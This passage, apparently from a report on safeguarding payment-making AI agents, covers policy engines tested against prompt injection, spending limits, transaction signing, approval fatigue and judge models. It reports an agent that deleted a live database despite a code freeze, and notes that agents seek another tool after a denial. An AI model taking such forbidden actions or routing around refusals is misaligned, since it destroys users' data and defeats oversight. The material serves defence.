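When a call could belong to more than one part of a policy, Sapien keeps each possibility, with its own variables. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of an agent that must forward Acme's invoice to accounting and also answer a question from Bob. Each job starts with a search of the inbox, so a search for "Bob" could count toward either job, and Sapien keeps both possibilities. It does the same after a search for "Acme". The policy lets the agent forward a message only if it is an Acme invoice from the search stored for the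 forwarding job. When the agent forwards the invoice, only one of the two possibilities meets this condition, so Sapien drops the other. The agent can therefore work in any sensible order without getting extra permissions.

Some requests can't be turned into a complete policy at the start. If Dana asks for everything on her to-do list to be done, the first policy permits only reading the list and leaves a hole after that step. After the agent reads the list, Sapien sends the text to the model that writes policies and fills the hole with the resulting rules. The new rules are only as trustworthy as the list. On one test task with an emailed to-do list, a plain list of allowed tools left out sending email because the request didn't mention it, and the task failed because the to-do list included a reply. Sapien filled the hole with a rule that allowed email only to the person who had sent the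 to-do list.

Finally, a condition can use a model to answer a narrow yes/no question, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a certain document. Unlike a general judge of the agent's behavior, the model is given only the two texts. An injected instruction may still make it wrongly answer "yes", but that answer can't add permissions. If the policy fixes Alice as the recipient, a bad summary can still go only to her.

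Sapien could catch all three errors in Dana's case if the generated policy is good enough. It would catch the changed account by checking it against the supplier records, and the wrong toner by comparing the cartridge with her last order or having a model check whether it fits the printer. It is less certain to stop the second payment than the automaton suggests, because it moves to the next state when a call returns. If the bank makes the payment but the confirmation gets lost, the outcome depends on whether the harness reports the timeout to Sapien as a completed call. If it doesn't, the automaton stays in the state before the first payment and will allow another. Each policy also covers only one task, so if Dana forgets and asks again on Friday, Sapien starts with a new automaton.

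Zhou and Zhang describe remedies that use records outside the task. Before a payment, the system reserves the permitted amount and holds it while the outcome is unknown. The bank can recognize a retry if both attempts have the same identifier. They warn that an agent may respond to a timeout by changing the plan, for example by splitting the payment or using a different tool, and then the identifiers may not match. For an invoice, Acme's invoice number would be a good identifier because it stays the same however the agent tries to pay.

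### What Sapien blocked and what it cost

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien on 97 short AgentDojo tasks and 108 longer ones from Toolathlon, which gives the agent over 600 tools in 32 applications. They used two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and two Gemini models, 3.1 Pro and 3.8 Flash. Because of the expense, they ran only Gemini 3.8 Flash on all the Toolathlon tasks and ran the other models on a random 20. They compared Sapien with an agent that had a list of permitted tools, which a model wrote for each task.

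Most such tests plant malicious instructions and count how often the agent obeys, so the policy looks better when the model is good at ignoring them. Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker completely controlled the agent, and asked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They also assumed that every yes/no question got the answer the attacker wanted. They treated only the writing of the original policy, and of any later rules based on untainted data, as safe. They counted an attack as blocked if the policy ruled out a tool it needed, and as successful if the policy permitted a known attack or a second agent found a permitted sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. They decided the remaining cases by hand.

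| | Attacks tested | Blocked by Sapien | Blocked by a list of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 per model | 93.2–95.2% | 82.7–86.8% |
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 212 | 64.6% | 32.4% |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks, four models | 40 per model | 62.5–85.0% | 22.5–35.0% |

The list of tools does well on AgentDojo because many of the attacks there need a tool that the task doesn't. The Toolathlon attacks use the task's own tools by design, as an attack on Dana's payment would, and Sapien's advantage is larger there. These figures can't be compared with Progent's 1.0%, which includes attacks that the model resisted by itself. The study also doesn't compare Sapien with rules on the inputs of single calls, like those of Progent or Conseca, so it shows that Sapien's rules beat a list of tools, but not how much of the gain comes from keeping track of earlier calls.

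Agents completed almost as many tasks under Sapien as without a policy. On AgentDojo, they completed 1 to 5 fewer of the 97 tasks, depending on the model, while agents restricted by the list of tools completed 0 to 2 fewer. On the full set of Toolathlon tasks, the success rate under Sapien came within 4% of the unrestricted agent's. On the 20-task subset, the four models together succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without it.

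The delay was a bigger drawback. An average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without it. On AgentDojo, the average was 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien and 12 to 62 without it. Most of the added time went into writing the policy, while checking a fixed rule took less than a millisecond. Paying an invoice is a short task, so Dana would probably wait a minute or more before her agent started. That would hardly matter for a bill due next week, but it would be annoying for a question about her calendar. A read-only policy could be prepared in advance for such questions.

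The refusals are more worrying for payments. When Sapien refuses a call, it reports which condition failed so that the agent can correct itself. On Toolathlon, the agent got past 84% of refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, Sapien refused 54 calls in 388 runs, but only 17 of those refusals were followed by an allowed call, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a refusal failed. Most of the refused calls would have changed something, such as the amount of a scheduled payment. If the policy wrongly refuses a search, the agent can try another search, but there may be only one way to pay Acme.

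The attacks that got through were of three kinds:

- **Attacks through meaning** made up 82.1% of the successful attacks on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon. In one Toolathlon task the agent has to compile interview feedback, and the attacker wants a rejected candidate to appear as a strong hire. The agent writes the right file in the right place with the wrong contents. This group also includes requests to follow instructions in a document that an attacker controls.
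- **Loose policies** made up 1.8% and 16%. Sapien's language could have expressed a tighter rule, but the model didn't write one. On AgentDojo, one policy fixed which payment the agent could edit but not the new recipient, which is much like Dana's changed account. Another used the wrong name for an input and so left the real one unrestricted. A check against the tool's definition would have found that mistake.
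- **Free reading** made up 16.1% on AgentDojo. Sapien often lets the agent read anything, because it may need to look around. An attacker who only wants the agent to visit a certain web page can take advantage of this.

The first figure for AgentDojo partly reflects the choice of attacks. One goal, making the agent output a certain sentence, accounted for 36% of the successful attacks. That goal involves no tool call, so no hook could have stopped it.

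### Where rules fail

Rules on inputs work well for a tool like `send_money`, whose inputs show what it will do, but badly for a shell, which can run any command, or a tool that can run any Python program. A rule would have to detect from the program's text whether it pays someone, which is easy to hide. Tiffany and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests by banning one such tool and requiring every policy to limit which terminal commands the agent could run, so their results don't apply to an agent with an unrestricted shell. Clicking on a screen poses a similar problem because the input is only a position. Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't yet handle agents that work this way, though a policy might one day limit clicks to certain regions of the screen.

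The hook can also miss some tool calls. One version of Progent sits between the agent and its outside tools. A user can install it without changing the agent, but it can't check calls to tools built into the agent. A second version, which developers add to the agent's code, covers those as well. Only the first version is practical for someone in Dana's position, so she would need to know whether her agent has a built-in browser or shell.

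Another weakness is that the model writes rules for data it hasn't seen. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked for the "London Luxury Hotel", but the database called it "London Luxury", so the rule blocked the right hotel. In another, the user asked to change a standing order for rent that the system had stored as a one-time payment, and a yes/no check applied the wording too literally. Dana's policy could also fail if the invoice has "1,840.00" as text and the bank expects the number 1840. Testing the rules on past invoices before relying on them would catch many of these errors. Loosening them until everything passes would be risky, since a rule loose enough to match the two hotel names might also match two different suppliers with similar names.

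Checking the meaning of text is the hardest case, and better tools won't solve it. A rule can require that the product listing contain the model number of Dana's last cartridge, but it can't establish that the listing is true. A seller can put twenty model numbers into the title of a cartridge that fits one printer. Asking a model the yes/no question may catch a careless listing, but it gives no protection in the worst case that Tiffany and colleagues assumed, where the seller has written the text to fool the model.

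## Limiting what a wrong action can cost

Some wrong actions will get past any policy engine, but a spending limit restricts how much money they can lose. The limit doesn't depend on knowing which payments Dana wants, so it still works if her specification is wrong or an attacker controls the agent.

### The kinds of limit

| Limit | What it bounds | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Per payment | The size of any one payment | Many small payments |
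| Per period | Spending in each day, week or month | The same loss again next period |
| Number of payments | Repeats | One large payment |
| Payee list | Who can receive money | Paying a listed payee twice or too much |
| Merchant category | The type of business | A bad purchase from a shop of the right type |
| Expiry | How long the permission lasts | Anything before then |
| Single-use card number | Reuse of the number, including by a thief | A wrong first payment |
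| Separate prepaid balance | All the money the agent can reach | Loss of the whole balance |

Card issuers offer most of these on virtual cards, which are card numbers without a physical card. When a shop submits a charge, the issuer authorizes or declines it, and the shop collects the money later, at capture. Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* lists limits per authorization and per period, and lists of allowed or blocked business categories and countries. A limit on one category doesn't block the others, so a $150 limit on office supplies does nothing about restaurants unless the user also restricts the card to office supplies. Marqeta's *Velocity Controls* can tie a limit to one particular merchant. (The Agent Payments Protocol, which a later section describes, has amount and budget fields too.)

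A "single-use" card may be cancelled after use or only locked. Stripe can cancel a card after a set number of payments. Fluz's *Create Single Use Virtual Cards* describes a lock that anyone with access to the card can reverse, so Fluz recommends adding a lifetime limit equal to the expected charge and an early lock date.

None of this helps if the agent can change its own limits. Under Mercury's *Agent cards*, only a person can create an agent's card, raise its limit or unfreeze it. Circle, which offers wallets for agents, emails a one-time code to confirm a change of limits, but this gives little protection if the agent can read the inbox.

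Users also have to choose where to keep the money an agent can spend. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues that a company should keep its money in one place and give agents only permission to spend it. This avoids leaving idle money in many small accounts, but the spending limit is only as reliable as the software enforcing it. Coinbase, a crypto company, offers agents a wallet with its own balance. If Dana puts $150 in such a wallet, a badly written rule can't expose the rest of her money.

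### Session keys

A programmable crypto wallet can enforce limits with a program on a blockchain. The owner keeps the main key and gives the agent a session key, a second key that lets it spend only within stated conditions. MetaMask's *Advanced Permissions (ERC-7715)* describes a setup in which the agent's session account can be empty and draw on the user's account, for example up to 10 USDC a day for a month. USDC is a token meant to be worth one dollar.

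With the fields from Base's *Use Spend Permissions*, a permission for Dana's toner, valid on December 7, 2026, might look like this:

```
account:    Dana's wallet
spender:    the agent's key
token:      USDC
allowance:  150000000      (150 USDC)
period:     86400          (one day, in seconds)
start:      1796601600
end:        1796688000
```

No field specifies the payee or the number of payments, so the agent could send the $150 to anyone, in one transfer or fifty. Ethereum's *ERC-7715*, a proposed standard for requesting such permissions, allows more types of rule but leaves enforcement to the wallet, so users have to trust their wallet software.

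### The worst loss

If each payment is at most $c$, the agent can make at most $n$ payments, and the total budget is $B$, then the worst loss is

$$L_{\max} = \min(n \times c,\; B).$$

For Dana's toner, $c$ is $150 and $n$ is 1, so she can lose at most $150. For the invoice, she can lose at most $1,840. If both permissions expire after one day, the most she can lose in total is $1,990.

A single permission for both jobs would have to allow two payments of up to $1,840 each, so the loss could reach $3,680 unless a total budget limited it to $1,990. This is another reason to keep the two jobs in separate records.

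Expiry matters even more, because if the two permissions renewed every day and nobody noticed a problem for 30 days, she could lose 30 × $1,990 = $59,700. Stripe's periods also start at a fixed time, midnight UTC, so an agent could spend one day's limit at 11:59 p.m. and the next day's two minutes later. The card limits in Lithic's *Spend Limits* avoid this by using a rolling window.

Card payments can also exceed the formula, because some shops may capture more than the issuer authorized. Airwallex's *Handle Overcaptures* lists a margin of up to 20% for restaurants and taxis and up to 15% for other online purchases. With a $150 limit, Dana could therefore be charged up to $172.50. To keep the charge under $150, she would have to set the limit at about $130, which would block even a $139 cartridge. According to Stripe's *Issuing transactions*, spending controls don't apply at capture.

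A shop can also send a "force post", a charge with no prior authorization. In an example from Stripe's *Issuing lifecycle controls*, a single-use card pays $15, Stripe cancels the card, and a force post then takes another $5, which card network rules require Stripe to process. A shop can probably still charge more than a card's limit even if, as Mercury tells customers, an agent "can never spend above these limits".

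### Why a running total needs one trusted counter

A limit on the number of payments or their total works only if the software has a record of all earlier payments. Suppose Dana's agent has a $150 budget and starts two toner orders at once, for $139 and $120. Both orders are checked while the recorded spending is still $0, so both pass and the agent spends $259.

The remedy is to check the total and reserve the money in a single step, one request at a time. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 reports of agents that overspent, mostly on calls to AI models, and tested several counters with agents working in parallel. The agents overspent in all 30 trials with an unprotected counter, but in none of the 30 trials with each of three safer designs, including a counter with a lock. But when the price isn't known beforehand, reserving ties up more money than the call needs. Khan's default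 method set aside four to six times the actual cost of a call.

Another option is to split the budget in advance. In *Concordat* (2026), a software framework for agents, an agent that delegates work also transfers part of its budget and can no longer spend that part. An early version allowed negative transfers, which let an agent increase its own budget.

Card issuers' spending totals aren't fully exact. Stripe's can lag by up to 30 seconds, which is a long time for an agent, and Lithic warns that its totals may let spending exceed the limit in rare cases. A company can keep its own counter and have Stripe check it before each charge, as Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes. If the company's server doesn't respond within two seconds, the card's default rules apply, so those should be tight as well. The contract behind Base's permissions stores the total for the current period itself, and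 a blockchain processes transfers in order, so two transfers can't use the same allowance.

A locked counter can still allow overspending if it returns money to the budget too early. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a budget of two payments divided between two workers. Worker B makes its payment. Worker A sends its own, but the reply gets lost, so the controller assumes the payment failed and returns A's share to the budget. B spends that share, and then A's payment goes through, making three payments on a budget of two. Zhou and Zhang's reservations prevent this by holding the money while the outcome is unknown. Zhu and Wang's method never returns the money without proof that the payment failed. If no proof arrives, that part of the budget can never be spent, but this is still better than paying Acme twice.

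### Split payments, refunds, currencies and cents

An agent can get around a $1,500 per-payment cap by paying $1,840 in two parts, so the cap needs to be paired with a limit on the number of payments or on their total. A limit on the total has to cover every card the agent can use. With the rules in Lithic's *Velocity Limit Rules*, a $500 daily limit can apply to each card or to the whole account. If it applies to each card, an agent with four cards can spend $2,000 a day.

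A spending limit can block a legitimate purchase if refunds don restore the budget. Lithic's monthly limits ignore refunds, so on a card with a $1,000 limit, a $900 purchase leaves only $100 to spend even after a full refund. If Dana had a $150 monthly limit of this kind and returned the wrong $139 cartridge, the limit would block the right one. Restoring the budget automatically can also go wrong, because Stripe calls matching refunds to purchases "an inexact science" and may link a refund to an unrelated purchase.

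A spending limit for foreign purchases needs a currency as well as a number. Otherwise, a price of 150 pounds will pass a limit of 150 dollars. Stripe converts the price to the card's currency before checking it against the limit, but the final charge may still differ if the exchange rate moves before the payment is captured.

Units are easier to get wrong. Lithic's velocity rules and Stripe both take amounts in cents, so $150 is 15000, while Marqeta takes 150.00. Coinbase uses a token's smallest unit, so 150 USDC is 150000000. A developer who enters 150 in Stripe sets a limit of $1.50 and will soon notice. One who enters 15000 in Marqeta sets a limit of $15,000, which will seem to work until something goes wrong. Zero removes the limit in Lithic's older card settings but blocks everything under its velocity rules. Each new limit is worth testing with a payment slightly above it.

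### Choosing the number

A spending limit should be no higher than what the user can afford to lose, because an attacker who controls the agent will spend all that the limit allows. Within that maximum, past spending shows which wanted purchases a given limit would have blocked. Suppose a company's agent makes 200 wanted purchases a month, and a cap of $400 per purchase would have blocked 10 of last month's, while a $900 cap would have blocked none. If one purchase in 1,000 is wrong, the company can expect 0.2 wrong purchases a month. The higher cap adds at most $500 to the loss from each, or $100 a month on average. The lower cap is therefore worth having only if each wanted purchase it blocks costs the company less than $10 in delay and attention.

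Past spending is an imperfect guide. It may include purchases that nobody wanted, and prices rise. Lithic lets customers run a rule in "shadow mode" first, to measure its effect before enforcing it. (Some bank rules tie limits to fraud rates, a matter for the section on scoring payments.)

No spending limit Dana chooses will separate wanted purchases from unwanted ones. The wrong cartridge costs $139, which is under $150. A $1,840 payment to a criminal is the same size as the right one, and only a payee list that includes account numbers as well as names would stop it. A limit of one invoice payment would stop the second payment, as long as the first was counted.

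### Actions without a price

Deleting a file or sending an email has no price, so a spending cap can't limit it. The simplest substitute is a cap on the number of actions. Zhu and Wang's budgets can allow, for example, 20 changes to a live system or a set number of disclosures to a particular recipient. Because a single export can contain every customer record, the cap should count files deleted, records exported or people emailed rather than calls.

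A second substitute is to let the agent act freely only where someone can undo the result. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort actions into five classes:

| Class | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Reading a file | Act |
| R1, restorable | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable at a known cost | Ordering goods that the shop will take back for a fee | Ask, or use an approved budget |
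| R3, hard to recover | Changing who has access to an account | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Sending private data to an outsider | Never act alone |

An action is fully restorable only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the user can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Sending a message fails the last condition even if the user later deletes it, because the recipient may already have seen it.

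Undoing an action can also cause damage. In one test, an agent changed a file, and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the file. Merging the texts removed only the agent's change, but when both edits were on the same line, the software had to leave the conflict for a person to resolve.

The classes are hard to assign. One of the two researchers, with AI help, reviewed 148 of the draft ratings and agreed with only 75, usually choosing a more serious class for the rest. The system also didn't reduce the number of questions. On 1,209 recorded harmless runs, it would have asked users 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that asked before every change. The system covered all 29 attacks, compared with 18 for the simple rule, because it also asked before letting an agent that had read data visit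 an unapproved web address. Such a visit looks like reading, but it can leak data to whoever runs the site.

Delaying an action is less burdensome. An email can wait ten minutes in an outbox, a deleted file can stay in the trash for a month, and the Acme payment can go out the morning after Dana is notified. A delay helps only if someone checks the action in that time, because if Dana ignores the notice, the criminal still gets the money a day later.

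Staging goes further by holding back a group of actions until they pass a check. In *Cordon* (2026), the agent works on local files that the system can restore, while emails and other outside effects wait in a queue. If the check fails, the system restores the files and discards the queue. Staging suits a batch of ten replies better than a negotiation, because the agent can't get an answer to an email that hasn't been sent.

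Few systems can undo an action once it has left the queue. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer could reverse an outside effect such as a payment. A disclosure can't be reversed once the recipient has read it, so any limit on recipients or records has to apply before the agent sends it.

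## Asking the user to confirm or sign

Dana may never recover a payment that goes to a criminal, so her agent could ask her before it pays. Her approval protects her only if she notices when something is wrong and the bank makes exactly the payment she approved. Software can ensure that the payment matches what she approved, but getting her to notice a bad payment is harder.

### Transaction signing

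In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a coding platform, erased a live database with records on about 1,200 executives, although its user had repeatedly told it to freeze the code. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture on controlling agents, notes that no person saw the exact command before it ran. It recommends having a person approve one exact action instead of a goal. In transaction signing, the approval is a cryptographic signature over the action's details.

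The software first freezes the action as a record. For Dana's invoice, it might be:

```json
{
  "action": "send_money",
  "payee": "Acme",
  "payee_account": "000123456789",
  "amount": "1840.00",
  "currency": "USD",
  "invoice": "A-2217",
  "earlier_payments_for_invoice": 0,
  "expires_at": "2026-12-07T15:15:00-05:00",
  "nonce": "7f3a91c4"
}
```

The nonce is a random value that the system accepts only once. The remaining steps are:

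1. A trusted display, meaning a screen or program outside the agent's control, shows Dana the details. It takes them from the record, never from the agent's description of it.
2. Dana approves. Her device computes a hash of the record and signs the hash with her private key.
3. Just before paying, the payment service computes a hash of the payment it is about to make and compares it with the signed one. It also checks that the approval hasn't expired and that nobody has paid the invoice in the meantime. If anything has changed, it stops and asks for a new approval.
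4. The service marks the nonce as used, makes the payment and stores a receipt with the bank's payment number.

UT Austin suggests that approvals expire after 15 minutes and warns against ever treating an absent approver as permission. The order within the last step also matters, because if the service marked the nonce as used only after the bank confirmed the payment, a lost confirmation would leave the approval valid and the agent could pay Acme again. Marking the nonce first may leave the invoice unpaid if the payment actually failed, but that is easier to fix.

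The nonce only prevents the agent from using one approval twice. If the agent prepares a new record for the same invoice, the record gets a new nonce, so only the check for earlier payments can stop a second payment.

### What you see is what you sign

Suppose Dana's agent controls the screen where she approves payments. A hijacked agent could show her "$1,840 to Acme" while her device signs a payment to someone else. The signature would be valid and every later check would pass. Security engineers therefore require that "what you see is what you sign", meaning the display must show the same data the device signs, in a form the user can understand.

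European payment rules have a similar requirement called dynamic linking. Under Article 5 of *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018), the bank must tell the customer the amount and the payee, and the approval code must be specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. The regulation does not prescribe a technology, so the code can be based on a one-time password or a digital signature.

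OneSpan's *Performing dynamic linking in a compliant, convenient way* describes how this can work on a phone. The bank's app shows the payment, the customer approves with a fingerprint or face scan, and the phone computes the code from the payment details. Other banks give customers a small device with its own screen, which displays the amount and payee before it produces a code. That device is safer for Dana if her agent can operate her phone. (The Agent Payments Protocol also has its own signing screen.)

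The rule is looser for batches of payments, where the code must be specific to the total and the payees. An agent paying twenty bills could swap two of the amounts without changing the total or the list of payees. To prevent this, the bank would have to make the code cover each amount as well.

People who are shown the details of an action may not check them. AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization*, tested bank approvals by text message with simulated attacks that altered the account number. The attacks succeeded 21% of the time when at least five digits changed and 61% of the time when only one did. A real thief would rarely control an account whose number is only one digit off, so 21% is probably the more realistic figure, though still high.

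If the false account number is on the invoice itself, a display that shows it accurately won't help Dana unless she knows Acme's real one. If she approves the payment, dynamic linking will only prevent later changes to it, so the money will still go to the criminal.

### The Bybit theft

On February 21, 2025, thieves stole $1.46 billion in cryptocurrency from a wallet belonging to Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. The wallet required signatures from at least three people. According to *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, the attackers had altered the web page where the signers reviewed transactions so that it showed them a legitimate one. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the request they actually signed gave the attackers control of the wallet.

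The signatures were genuine, and the blockchain executed what the signers had signed. The failure was in the display, and having several signers didn't help because they all relied on the same altered page.

Each signer also had a separate signing device, which could have served as a trusted display. The signers didn't check the full details on it, but Rivas and colleagues note that the underlying data wasn't readable by humans and that the real and false requests were easy to confuse. Approving data one can't interpret is called blind signing. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) advised signers to compute the transaction's hash on a separate computer and compare it with the one on the signing device. A mismatch would expose a substitution, but few people will compare long strings of characters every day.

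Wallet makers and the Ethereum Foundation have since tried to make the requests readable. *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) announced an open standard in May 2026 under which developers publish a description of what each kind of transaction does, so that wallets can show a sentence instead of code. Unchained's *Ethereum Foundation Launches Clear Signing Standard to End Blind Signing Exploits* explains that one part of the standard, ERC-7730, sets the format of the descriptions, and another, ERC-8176, lets independent reviewers vouch for their accuracy. Each wallet decides which reviewers to trust. Because the descriptions are separate from the transactions, a wrong description could still mislead a signer. Wallet makers also don't have to adopt the standard.

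A readable screen also doesn't protect against an attacker who can get a transaction authorized without anyone seeing it. In October 2026, thieves took $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest crypto exchange. According to the analysis firm TRM Labs, cited in Reuters' *Gone in 20 minutes* (2026), the attackers had compromised the infrastructure that authorizes transactions and could issue instructions themselves.

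### How often people notice a bad request

Even when the display is accurate, people may approve an action without reading what it says. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who used the coding agent and answered its permission prompts. Once in each session, the text of a normal prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it. Anthropic's automatic check, a second model that reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

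The testers also got worse during a session. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early on, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is usually called approval fatigue. The automatic check's rate stayed flat.

The experiment has limits. Participants worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had little to lose by clicking "approve". But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic was also studying its own product, and published the results to justify making the automatic check the default. The prompts contained computer commands, which are harder to judge than a payment, so Dana might notice a wrong payee more often than 13.6% of the time.

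People do better when they expect trouble. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Volunteers who saw only a short description of each action still stopped 45% of the bad ones. In ordinary use, almost every request is fine, so users have much less reason to stay alert.

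Anthropic's usage data is consistent with this. Users approve 97% of single permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents. We could conclude little from the 97% alone, since a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless, but it is more worrying alongside the experiment. The 39% is encouraging, though users may reject a plan because they prefer another design, not because they spotted a danger. Users also approve a plan before some details are known. For example, a user could reasonably approve the plan "Pay the Acme invoice" before the false account number appears.

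Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so different kinds of work may explain part of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

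Many users turn the prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever is in that file.

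*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. If Dana approves twenty payments in a row, software shouldn't treat that as strong evidence that she would approve the next one unseen. Agents are designed to look for another way after a denial, so if Dana refuses the payment to Acme, the system should record that she doesn't want this payment made. Otherwise, the agent may try to make it with another tool.

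### When to ask

Each unnecessary question costs Dana time and makes her less likely to read the next one. A simple rule is to ask if

$$p \times L \times r > c,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the action is unwanted, $L$ is the loss if it goes ahead, $r$ is the chance that the user notices the problem when asked, and $c$ is the cost of the interruption.

Suppose 0.5% of invoice payments are unwanted and the money is unrecoverable. The expected loss on Acme's invoice is then 0.005 × $1,840 = $9.20. If Dana notices bad payments as rarely as the testers noticed bad commands, asking her saves 13.6% of that, or $1.25. If she notices half of them, it saves $4.60. If interrupting her costs $2, asking is worthwhile only in the second case. Asking breaks even when she notices 22% of bad payments ($r$ = 22%), so a better screen could make it worthwhile.

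Besides Dana's reading time, the cost $c$ includes the effect of each prompt on how well she checks later ones, and the risk that she refuses a payment she wanted. If a run of trivial prompts lowers her detection rate from 17% to 5%, asking about the next $1,840 invoice saves $1.10 less. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers denied between 8% and 14% of the harmless requests, depending on the screen. If a wrongly refused invoice costs Dana $10 in late fees and phone calls, a 10% chance of refusing it adds about $1 to the cost of asking.

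The rule is more useful after other checks have run, because their results change $p$. If the account matches the supplier records and nobody has paid this invoice, $p$ might fall to 0.05%. Asking then saves only 46 cents on average, even if Dana notices half of all bad payments, so the agent should usually pay without asking. If the invoice shows a new account, $p$ might rise to 20%. The expected loss is then $368, and asking saves about $50 on average even if Dana notices only 13.6% of bad payments. These values of $p$ are guesses, but the two cases are so far apart that the guesses don't need to be accurate.

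The rule's weakness is that nobody can reliably price a leaked file or an insulting email. UT Austin instead sorts actions by their consequences, much as Waghmare and Sufi do, and requires two people's approval before an agent deletes data. Sorting actions this way is easier to build, but a $5 payment would be handled like an $1,840 one. A sensible compromise is to use categories for actions without a price and the formula for payments.

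Some people will want to be asked regardless. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Mastercard lets cardholders require approval before an agent checks out. In a survey of US and UK fashion shoppers, only 7% said they would let an AI assistant buy things under preset conditions without their approval. They may change their minds after many prompts, but an agent that asks too often at first is easier to forgive than one that starts out buying things without approval.

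### What a good request contains

The same study by Hossain and colleagues compared four approval screens, with 20 volunteers for each. In one scenario, a user lets the agent send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv, and the request doesn't show that the agent built the file from the raw invoice data.

| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
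|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Also the exact inputs of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more of the facts. The gain from organizing them is less certain. After adjustment, it was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 bad requests on each of the last two screens.

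Most existing prompts resemble the top of this table. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, commonly used prompts mostly show a raw command on one line, with richer displays for plans and file edits.

People also look at only part of what a screen shows. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (Qin and Duan, 2026) surveyed 50 crypto wallet users and found that 78% checked the amount and 71% the recipient, but few checked details such as the expiration time. In a later experiment with 128 people, Qin and Duan added a plain-language summary and risk warnings to the wallet's screen. Participants who saw this version identified risky requests more accurately and reported less mental effort.

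For Dana's invoice, this suggests putting the one suspicious fact at the top, where she can't miss it. Software should compare the account numbers, since people are bad at it. The request should quote her own words and give the exact payment. It should also show whether she can undo the action, as *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends. If the invoice shows a new account, the request could read:

```
ACME'S BANK ACCOUNT HAS CHANGED

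You asked:         "Pay this month's Acme invoice"
Payment:           $1,840.00, once, for invoice A-2217
Account on file:   000123456789 (paid 14 times, last on Nov 6)
Account on invoice: 000987654321 (never paid before)
Source of change:  the emailed invoice only
Earlier attempts:  none
If this is wrong:  you may not get the money back

Call Acme at the number in your supplier records before paying.

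[ Hold payment ]    [ I called Acme and confirmed the new account ]
```

The software should build this request from its own records and leave out the agent's explanations. The telephone number must come from the supplier records, since a forged invoice may carry the forger's number. The request deliberately has no "Approve" button. Dana can still lie about having called, but lying is harder than clicking a button out of habit.

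The line about earlier attempts protects Dana from the double payment. Without it, a second request for $1,840 would look just like the first, and she might assume the first had failed. If the bank's confirmation got lost, the line should read "one today at 2:10 p.m., result unknown".

The toner request needs different details, namely the model numbers of this cartridge and the last one ordered. If the request reads only "Buy toner for $139?", the user would approve it. She has a chance to catch the mistake if it includes "This cartridge is a TN-60. Your last order was a TN-40."

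## Having a second model judge the action

A policy engine can check that a cartridge costs less than $150, but it can't read a product page and work out whether the cartridge fits Dana's printer. A judge model is a second AI model that does this kind of reading for her. It compares each proposed action with what the user asked for, then allows or blocks it, so nobody has to write a rule for each case in advance. For example, if a user asks "can we fix this?" and the agent starts deleting files, a judge can recognize that the user asked a question rather than gave an order.

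A judge can also misread a request, and an attacker can write text to fool it. Its accuracy depends heavily on what information it is given, and choosing that information is harder than it seems.

### Automatic approval in Claude Code

By November 2026, auto mode was the built-in starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). It handles a tool call in up to five steps:

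1. Fixed rules come first. If the user has a rule that denies an action or requires a question, that rule applies before the judge gets involved, as Anthropic's documentation explains.
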